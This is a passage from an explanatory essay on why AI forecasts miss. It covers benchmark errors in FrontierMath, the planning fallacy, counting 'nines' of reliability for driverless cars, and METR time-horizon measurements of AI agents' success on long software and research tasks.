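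The faults in FrontierMath took longer to find. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues had a sample of problems reviewed a second time and estimated that about one in 20 contained an error. The 2026 review found errors in 42% of problems. QbitAI reports that OpenAI noticed more faults than expected while testing its models, and that Epoch then used two AI models to flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to check. Spotting an error in the official answer to a research-level problem may have required a solver that could find the correct answer.

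These errors also change how we should read an earlier sign of a tail. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and that 32 more runs of GPT-5 had added only one new problem. Many of the remaining problems must have been impossible to get right because of errors in the questions or the answers, though some probably were much harder, as they appeared to be at the time.

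### When a test is finished but a job isn't

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model can do a job because it has solved every question in a test. A fixed set of questions contains a limited number of unusual cases, whereas a taxi fleet keeps meeting new kinds of situation for as long as it drives.

Of the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4, two are public and 41 are private. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Even a perfect score would show only that its failure rate on similar problems was below about 7%, by the same rule used to calculate how many miles a car must drive to be proven safe. The test is too small to establish 99% reliability, let alone 99.9%.

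Tests can also differ from jobs by allowing repeated attempts. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI. That cuts the failure rate fifteenfold, more than the tenfold cut that adds a nine of reliability. Four independent attempts at an 88.0% success rate would have solved 99.98%, so Astra's failures were concentrated in a few hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained less, going from 55.9% to 68.7%. Extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked, and some tasks, such as driving toward a school bus, allow only one.

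### Five features that separate the cases

Compared with driving, the tasks that AI finished early tended to have a narrower range of inputs, limited by rules or a fixed list of questions. People or software could check answers with little effort, so developers could train a model on large numbers of its own attempts. The system could usually try again after a mistake, and mistakes did little harm. Developers could also often generate more training data, as they did by having AlphaGo play itself.

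In the tail model, new kinds of situation can run out when the inputs are closed. Generated data and easy checking make it easier to expose a system to more situations. Retries reduce the failures that reach the user, and users need fewer nines of reliability when a failure does little harm. The table applies these features to the cases so far. Its entries are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

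| Task | Inputs | Cheap to check? | Retries? | Cost of failure | Can developers generate data? | Forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Closed | Yes | In training | Low | Yes | Late miss |
| Chess | Closed | Yes | In training | Low | Yes | Early miss |
| Protein structure | Fairly closed | No, needs a laboratory | Yes | Low | Partly | Surprise, but no dated forecast |
| MATH and FrontierMath | Fixed set | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | Late miss |
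| ARC-AGI-2 | Fixed set | Yes | A second try | Low | Yes | Fast, but no dated forecast |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fixed set, wide subjects | Yes | Possible | Low | Partly | Slower, not scored |
| Recognising altered images | Fixed photos, attacker's changes | Yes | In training | Low | Yes | Early miss |
| Dictation | Open | Yes, by the speaker | Yes | Usually low | Partly | Early miss by a few years |
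| General translation | Open | No | With an editor | Varies | Partly | Early miss by decades |
| Reading medical scans | Open, except in screening | No | With a second reader | High | Hardly | Early miss at five years |
| Driverless taxis | Open | Only afterwards | No | High | In simulation | Mostly early misses |

No single feature of a task is enough to predict how soon AI will be able to do it. Dictation and driverless taxis both have to handle an open-ended range of inputs, but dictation became useful at much lower reliability because its errors are easy to correct.

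### Where the classification fails

Of the tasks in the table, chess fits the pattern least well. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Chess has the same features as Go, yet Simon's forecast was far too early and the forecasts for Go were too late. The features describe a task, but whether a forecast misses also depends on what the forecaster expected. At best, we can use them to predict how the work will go once the basic method is good enough, but not when somebody will find that method.

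The altered images are another exception. Progress was slower than forecast even though results are easy to check, costs are low and data is plentiful. This may be because the inputs are open when an attacker can choose the changes, but changing the definition of open inputs after seeing the result makes the classification hard to disprove.

Go programs have a similar weakness. In 2023 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program, using a strategy that other software had found by searching for the program's blind spots. The program could beat the best players in ordinary games but still failed in rare situations. Such a failure only loses a game, so few people would deny that AI had finished the task.

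Protein structure doesn't fit neatly either. Checking a prediction can take months of laboratory work, and AlphaFold 2's developers couldn't generate those results on a computer. They relied on a public collection of known structures that laboratories had spent decades building. A large stock of good data can evidently make up for being unable to produce more. Translation has also benefited from text people had already written, though its inputs are still just as open-ended.

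Benchmarks also include too many tasks of the kind AI learns quickly, because test designers often choose problems that can be graded automatically. Besiroglu and colleagues, for practical reasons, chose only problems whose answers a computer could verify. A May 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* argues that new reasoning tests must give up at least one of four conveniences, including easy grading. Scores may rise more slowly on tests that are harder to grade.

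The table has only eleven rows, and its five features tend to occur together, so it can't show which feature matters most. It was also written after the outcomes were known, when almost any sensible list could be made to fit them. A fairer test would apply the classification to a task whose outcome isn't yet known.

Proving open conjectures is a good candidate for a task that AI did sooner than forecast. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that no one had settled by August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Checking therefore takes little effort, errors do no harm, and a system can try again as often as the budget allows. Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%.

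Judging by the five features, that score should rise quickly, without a slow finish. But the people who wrote the Tier 4 problems already knew the answers, while nobody knows whether current mathematics is enough to settle all 68 conjectures. If progress stalls at, say, 50%, the classification will need a sixth feature, which is whether anyone has done the task before.

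## Why do confident forecasts err towards early dates, and how can they be corrected?

The long tail alone can't explain why so many forecast dates come out too early. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate how long their own work will take, but the delays they measured are much smaller than the errors in Musk's dates. Money and publicity probably explain some of the rest. It is also doubtful that most forecasters were too optimistic about driverless cars, because people tend to remember the boldest forecasts. Estimating from the number of nines of reliability still needed, and how long the earlier ones took, usually gives a better date than extrapolating from a demonstration, though it can also be far off.

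### Mistaking a first step for most of the way

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, described a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). In 1958 Herbert Simon and two colleagues wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed for a computer to prove an important theorem and compose good music. They based this partly on a chess program they hadn't finished debugging. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

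Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved some school theorems in 1959. The next year, Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. They weren't, and Dreyfus called this the first prediction short-range enough to have already been "totally discredited".

Bar-Hillel's "80% fallacy" is much the same mistake in machine translation research. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits him with the term "first step fallacy", which means treating a limited early success as a sign that the whole project will succeed. Dreyfus compares this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky.

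The comparison fits a project that is on the wrong path. Driverless cars were on a workable path, but forecasters underestimated how far they had to go. A car that gets through 99.9% of miles without a serious failure, and needs to reach 99.9999%, has made real progress but has only three of the six nines required.

Dreyfus himself was too pessimistic. In 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him at chess. In 2012 he wrote that there was no reason to think we were making progress towards AI. That same year, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the boom in deep learning. In his defence, neural networks are very different from the programs he had criticised in 1965. An early success is a poor guide to how much work remains, but it doesn't show that the rest is impossible.

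### Underestimating one's own work

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described a "planning fallacy", in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their own schedules. They blamed an "internal approach", working through the details of the project at hand without asking how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. If there are ten such risks, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a delay, the chance of avoiding them all is about 35%. People who add a margin for delays usually add too little, because they start from the original date and don't move far enough from it.

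Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. *Backward planning* reports that other researchers have since found the same tendency to underestimate completion times in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

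In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their remarks were about their plans, 3% were about what might go wrong and 1% were about past problems. When students explained why they had missed earlier predictions, they tended to blame temporary causes that applied only to that piece of work. Someone who explains every delay this way can miss many dates without changing how they forecast.

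The students' theses took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. Christiano's first bet on ten cities was off by a similar factor, about 1.4. But an error of that size can't explain how far off Musk was. He said in October 2015 that Tesla would have full autonomy in about three years, and more than eleven years later it doesn't.

The planning fallacy applies to people's own projects. When Buehler and colleagues asked outside observers to predict when students would finish a computer assignment, the observers expected 8.5 days on average and the students took 6.8. This suggests that people in the driverless-car industry would have been more optimistic than outsiders. But among the people Christiano asked, those who worked on the cars were the most sceptical, though they may have been judging the industry as a whole and not their own projects. The experiments are therefore better evidence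 about a company forecasting its own product than about forecasters in general.

### Problems hidden behind other problems

Even a careful planner can't allow individually for problems nobody has found yet. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post argued that engineers often solve what everyone took to be the main obstacle, then discover many smaller ones between them and a usable product. Developers can't learn much about how a self-driving car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and they won't see it reach many fire scenes while it still stops for every plastic bag. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete, a problem few engineers would have listed ten years earlier.

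Suppose that solving each problem reveals, on average, 0.8 new ones of similar difficulty. A team that can see 100 problems will have to solve about 500, because the total is the visible number divided by 1 − 0.8. If each solution reveals 0.9 new problems, the total is 1,000. If each reveals one or more, the list doesn't get shorter on average. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate its own rate by recording how many new problems its engineers open for each one they close.

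Hidden problems only partly excuse forecasts that are too early, however. Forecasters could know without building a driverless car that roads have rain, roadworks and police officers directing traffic. A forecaster who has already met several unexpected problems can also expect more without knowing what they will be.

### Money and attention

Karpathy told Patel that fundraising and attention-seeking were to blame for much of the talk of very short AI timelines. He offered no data, but this is plausible. A start-up that promises a product in two years will raise money more easily than one that promises it in ten, and journalists are more likely to quote it.

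The "corporate puffery" ruling in the Tesla investors' lawsuit suggests that a chief executive can be wrong about such dates for years with few legal consequences. It doesn't show what Musk believed, because it was about whether investors could hold the company to his words. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the investors could try again.

People also underestimate without any such incentive. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the study was about the accuracy of their predictions, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. Across both groups, schoolwork that the students expected to finish in 5.8 days took 10.7. Kahneman and Tversky write that the planning fallacy often occurs even when people are penalised for underestimating.

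But incentives may make the error larger. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House estimated that it would be finished in early 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. It took about 2.7 times as long as planned, compared with 1.6 times for the theses. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of such projects may deliberately give low estimates to win political approval, but also that new technology often turns out to be harder than supporters expect. Both explanations could apply to Tesla, and the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

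### Were most forecasters too optimistic?

All these explanations assume that forecasters as a group named dates that were too early. Christiano doubts this, because almost everyone he spoke to in 2016 thought a 50% chance of ten cities by 2023 was too high.

Selective reporting and memory could make forecasters as a group look optimistic. Suppose twenty people forecast when a product will arrive, and it will actually take ten years. Their forecasts aren't biased towards early or late dates, but are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. If the forecasts follow a lognormal distribution, the earliest will usually be a little under three years. If journalists report that one and readers forget the others, people will later say that "the experts" expected the product in three years. Musk also repeated his forecast so often that one person's opinion can look like a consensus.

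A 2016 survey also produced a more cautious forecast. Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various tasks, and 352 replied. Their median date for driving a truck was 2027, eleven years away, when Christiano was allowing seven years for taxis in ten cities and Musk two or three for full autonomy. That date hasn't passed, so we can't score the forecast yet. Most respondents weren't specialists in driving, and about four in five of those invited didn't reply. But their dates weren't always too early, since they gave 2026 for writing a high-school essay, which language models could do several years before then.

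The professional forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH are further evidence against a general tendency to name early dates, and Christiano says his own predictions about AI have missed about equally often in each direction. The record does suggest that forecasts tend to be too early when they come from people who are promoting a product, or who extrapolate from a demonstration without asking how reliable the product needs to be.

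### Correcting a forecast with past forecasts

Kahneman and Tversky proposed correcting forecasts with data from similar past cases. The forecaster finds out how long a class of comparable projects took, makes an intuitive estimate for the new project, and moves that estimate towards the class average. The less reliable the forecaster judges such estimates to have been, the further the estimate should move. Suppose a team expects to finish in two years, comparable projects took eight on average, and the correlation between estimates and results is 0.3. In the simplest version of the method, the corrected forecast is 8 − 0.3 × (8 − 2), or 6.2 years. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had evaluated the procedure systematically.

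Comparable projects are hard to find for a new technology. Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing overruns in such cases, since the planners of otherwise dissimilar projects may be unrealistic in similar ways. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later did this by comparing predicted and actual costs in a large sample, according to *Planning for the planning fallacy*. The table uses calculated ratios to make a similar comparison for the time allowed in eight AI forecasts.

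| Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: machine translation (free public service) | 5 | 43 | 8.6 |
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Musk, 2015: full autonomy | 3 | More than 11 | More than 3.7 |
| Gates, 1997: speech recognition as a standard feature | 10 | About 14 | 1.4 |
| Christiano, 2016: ride services in ten cities | 7.25 | About 10 | 1.4 |
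| Christiano, 2023: ten of the 50 largest cities | 2.5 | 2.7 to 3.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Professional forecasters, 2021: 50% on MATH | About 4 | Under 1 | About 0.2 |
| Coulom, 2014: beating a top Go player | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

The median ratio is 1.4, so this correction would turn a forecast of five years into one of seven. But the ratios run from 0.2 to 8.6, so the same forecast could become anything from one year to 43. The forecasts are also mostly famous ones, and a representative sample would probably contain fewer extreme misses.

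Removing a bias doesn't necessarily make individual forecasts more accurate. Buehler and colleagues asked some students to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished, and then describe how the same thing could happen with their new assignment. On average, these students predicted they would take 7.0 days, and they took 7.0. Their typical error was still 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who got no such help, because they were too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic. Recalling past assignments without connecting them to the new one didn't remove the bias.

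### Counting the remaining nines

A forecaster can narrow the range with measurements of the system itself. They first need an exact description of the event, including where the system will work, who can use it and whether anyone will supervise it. They then need the system's current failure rate and the rate the event requires, in the same unit and for the same operating domain.

Suppose a car has one serious failure per 1,000 miles and needs to have no more than one per million. That is a thousandfold improvement, or three nines. If the last few nines took two years each, the next three should take six years. If past nines took from 1.5 to 4 years each, the range is 4.5 to 12 years. Karpathy's recollection of two or three nines in about five years at Tesla would give 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, though a forecaster should prefer logged failures to anyone's memory. As the tail model showed,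 a steady pace usually depends on exposure continuing to grow quickly.

Showing that the car is good enough then takes three million failure-free miles, or about ten months for a fleet driving 10,000 miles a day. But a car that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of getting that far without failing. A car ten times more reliable would have a 74% chance, but adding that extra nine of reliability, at two years per nine, would take longer than the test. A company could instead run a longer test that allows a few failures, or open its service before it has this proof, as Waymo did.

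Roll-out comes last, and the time it takes depends on the event being forecast. In the table below, the event is a public service in ten cities. The figures for proof and roll-out are invented too.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining three nines | 4.5 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Proof | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Roll-out to ten cities | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 19 |

The low total assumes that every stage goes well and the high total assumes that every stage goes badly, so the range between them is wider than a typical 80% range. It also extends further on the late side, which a forecast that gave only the middle figure, about seven years for a service in one city, would hide.

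Small changes to how the forecast event is defined can matter more than careful measurement. If the car must fail no more than once in ten million miles, the required reliability rises by one nine, which adds two years to the forecast. Good remote assistance could remove a nine from the requirement.

### When the count goes wrong

The method does badly when tested on Tesla. In June 2025, Electrek's rough figures implied that Tesla's software needed about two more nines of reliability. At Karpathy's pace, that would have taken 3.3 to 5 years, until sometime between autumn 2028 and mid-2030. But Tesla had unsupervised cars in eight metropolitan areas by late November 2026.

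Most of the error probably comes from how the event was described. Electrek's figures covered customers' cars on all kinds of roads, while the Robotaxi service operates in small zones with remote staff who can help. Tesla's software may also have improved faster than Karpathy's pace, but its published data don't show how much. To count nines for a small zone, a forecaster would have needed the failure rate in that zone, which Tesla hadn't published.

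A new method can also make the past pace of progress a poor guide. Extrapolating from earlier Go programs would have given a date that was much too late, because AlphaGo improved faster than they did. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the probability of a new method separately. If a method that greatly speeds up progress has a 10% chance of appearing each year, the chance of getting one within six years is about 47%. The low end of the forecast range should then be earlier than the pace of past nines suggests.

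Progress can also slow down. Some driving networks stopped improving in simulation, but their progress would have looked steady to anyone who measured only the early gains. A forecaster should check whether the most recent nine of reliability took longer to reach than the one before it, and move the date back if it did.

The count can't start until a system does the task well enough to have a meaningful failure rate. In 1957, no chess program was strong enough for Simon to measure how quickly it was approaching the world champion. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with few, if any, useful precedents. For events like these, a very wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a precise date, and it helps to revise the forecast as results come in, as Steinhardt did with MATH.

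## Do today's AI agents have the same reliability gap?

Today's AI agents have a reliability gap too. An agent that completes five-hour software tasks half the time may succeed four times out of five only on tasks that take half an hour. Nobody has good measurements of what agents can do 99 times out of 100, and estimates depend mostly on which curve the estimator chooses. If recent trends continue and a simple formula holds, agents gain a nine of reliability (such as going from 90% to 99%) about every 13 months on tasks of a given length, though figures from inside OpenAI suggest something closer to two years. Software developers can make up for part of the gap by checking an agent's work before they use it, but a taxi company can't check a turn before its car makes it.

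### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs. The agent is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

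When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the horizon measure, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. That horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a record 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

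Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. That is about nine times the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 a few months earlier, but METR had changed its set of tasks and corrected a statistical mistake in between, so part of the jump may not be real. The change of tasks probably mattered little, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set in January, most of the results fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

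METR's staff have warned people not to take the newest values literally. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Her colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). From May 2026, METR's page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

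On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. If a working week means 40 hours, AI has reached her 80th percentile a month early.

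### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. A long task has many steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. If the chance of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a human, the chance of success decays exponentially with task length. An agent then completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon and acts as a half-life.

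Setting 2^(−t/T) equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of t = T × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32T. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is 0.0145T and the 99.9% horizon is 0.0014T. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was only 27 minutes, so the gap between occasional and fairly dependable success was wider than the formula implies.

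Later analysts fitted Weibull curves, which allow the failure rate per minute (the hazard rate) to change as tasks get longer. The curve's shape parameter is 1 when the rate is constant and below 1 when it declines. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Fergus Hamilton found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind, writing in February 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

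With a declining failure rate, success on very long tasks falls off more slowly than Ord first thought. But for the same 50% horizon, more of the failures have to come in short tasks, so the tasks an agent can do with high reliability are shorter. The table shows three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last column uses the kind of curve METR fits, drawn through an 80% horizon of 4 hours. All the figures are calculated, and the rows above 80% are extrapolations.

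| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's kind of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 4 h |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 42 min | 1 h 47 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 50 seconds | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 58 seconds |

At 80% reliability, the highest estimate is about twice the lowest, but at 99.9% it is about 80 times the lowest. In a preprint that Zhao cites, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that the choice of curve hardly affects the trend in the 50% horizon but affects every forecast of high reliability.

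METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could create a false ceiling like the one in SWE-bench Verified. Under the rule used for driverless cars, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks without a failure to show 99% success, and about 3,000 to show 99.9%. The METR data that Zhao analysed had 228 tasks of all lengths.

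In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody knows whether the trend holds at 95% or 99%. METR expects it to hold because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about the growth rate, but it doesn't show which row of the table an agent has reached.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The declining failure rate may not mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Two tasks that each take a person eight hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and mixing easier and harder tasks also produces a declining failure rate.

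As an invented example, suppose that half the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent will succeed on about 36% of eight-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy, and on 25% of 16-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, from 36% to 13%. The overall success rate therefore falls more slowly than a single failure rate would predict, even though the failure rate on each task stays constant.

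Zhao proves that curves of the kind METR fits can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precise the data. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If the failure rate on each task is constant, the chance that two attempts both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt succeeds on tasks twice as long. If agents became less likely to fail as a task went on, two successes would be rarer than one success on tasks twice as long.

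For the five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao found that two successes were more common, which points to a rising failure rate. The newer data gave a less clear answer. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models differed clearly from a constant rate. The test assumes that tasks hard for their length are equally common at every length, which the data can't confirm. A rising rate could mean either that mistakes compound during a task or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it.

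It is much clearer that agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

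Zhao also cites an analysis of how long a task can be before an agent's chance of succeeding four times in a row drops to 50%. On average, that length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant.

An agent with a 50% success rate may therefore complete some tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance at each. If users could tell in advance which tasks it always completes, they could give it only those, much as Waymo keeps its cars inside an operating domain. Retrying the tasks it always fails wastes money. The average success rate doesn't distinguish between these tasks, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, predictability and robustness as separate properties to measure alongside accuracy.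 For someone choosing what to delegate, predictability may matter more than the average success rate.

### How long a nine takes

Under Ord's formula, an agent's failure rate on short tasks is nearly proportional to t/T. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting that rate tenfold, which for tasks of a fixed length requires T to grow about tenfold, or 3.3 to 3.4 doublings. Each nine would take a little over 13 months if T doubles every four months, about a year at the 3.6-month pace reported in November, and about two years at the seven-month pace measured since 2019.

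An agent with a T of 16 hours would complete a one-hour task about 96% of the time. Reaching 99% requires a T of 69 hours, 99.9% requires 693 hours, and 99.99% requires about 6,900 hours, or more than three working years. If T doubles every four months, agents would reach these three levels about 8, 22 and 35 months later.

As in the power-law model of driving, this steady pace depends on exponential growth, in this case of T. It depends just as much on the shape of the curve. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, T would have to grow 46-fold for each additional nine, which takes about 22 months if T doubles every four months.

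Some failures also have little to do with task length. If 2% of requests are too ambiguous for anyone to carry out correctly, or depend on a tool that doesn't work, no increase in T will lift success above 98%. The agent would have to notice the problem and ask, which is a different ability from getting through a long task.

METR's tasks are also easier in some ways than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's own researchers have listed the differences: software must be able to score the answer, no other people or agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and very few of the tasks punish a single mistake. The last difference matters most for a comparison with driving. METR has also found that agents score much lower when people judge the whole of their work than when software checks the result.

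The pace may also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with several other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The estimate of 13 months per nine is therefore an estimate only for well-specified, automatically scored software tasks.

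### What happens with real research work

*Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI's own researchers give them. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These figures fit the pattern in METR's data. If the failure rate were constant and the same for every task, doubling task length would have cut October's 46% success rate to about 21%, but agents still succeeded on 35% of tasks.

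They also suggest a slower pace. Assuming the tasks are three and six hours long, Ord's formula gives a T of 1.4 hours in March and 2.7 in October from the shorter tasks, and 2.0 and 4.0 hours from the longer ones. T therefore doubled in slightly more than seven months, and at that rate a nine would take about two years. This is a rough calculation from two sets of figures. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers may also have started to delegate harder tasks, in which case agents improved faster than the figures show.

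Naam estimates that the horizon on real work at 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work, and that the gap is growing.

Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as two hours might therefore take that person 12 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the benchmark figures would still be three to four times too long. That error is substantial but much smaller than the original gap, and at four months per doubling, the benchmark trend grows by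 that much in about eight months.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Without help, OpenAI's agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one. They succeeded on 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. METR found a similar weakness in tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

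Ease of checking may explain part of this, since it helped to separate the tasks that AI finished early from those it finished late. But it doesn't explain everything, because the code that OpenAI's agents wrote least well should be easier to test than a research idea.

### Is software like driving?

Karpathy told Patel that production software needs the same kind of reliability as driving, because a single mistake can open a security hole. Christiano, who lost the bets on driverless taxis, thinks software is different because developers can test and review code before anyone depends on it.

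The arithmetic supports Christiano if the checks are good. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its changes to a program right, and tests and reviewers catch nine out of ten of the faulty ones. About 99% of the accepted changes will then be right, and a second independent check could raise that to about 99.9%. Checks are seldom fully independent, though. A reviewer and an agent can both misunderstand what the customer wanted, and if the agent also wrote the tests, the tests may contain the same mistake.

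How OpenAI's researchers use agents also supports him. Like dictation software, the agents are useful long before they are reliable. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Yet agents on their own were completing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, well below the 90% that counts as one nine of reliability.

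This takes a lot of human supervision. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI counted as successful earlier in 2026 needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance about four times per 100 rides. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks are much longer than a taxi ride. But on long tasks, agents are closer to supervised driving than to a driverless service.

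Reviewers also have to notice when something is wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Some OpenAI researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste" and that people have to review their work closely before using it at scale.

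If checking uses up much of the time agents save, people can feel that their own productivity has risen far more than their company's has. METR found some evidence of this when it studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. On Anthropic's index, its models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

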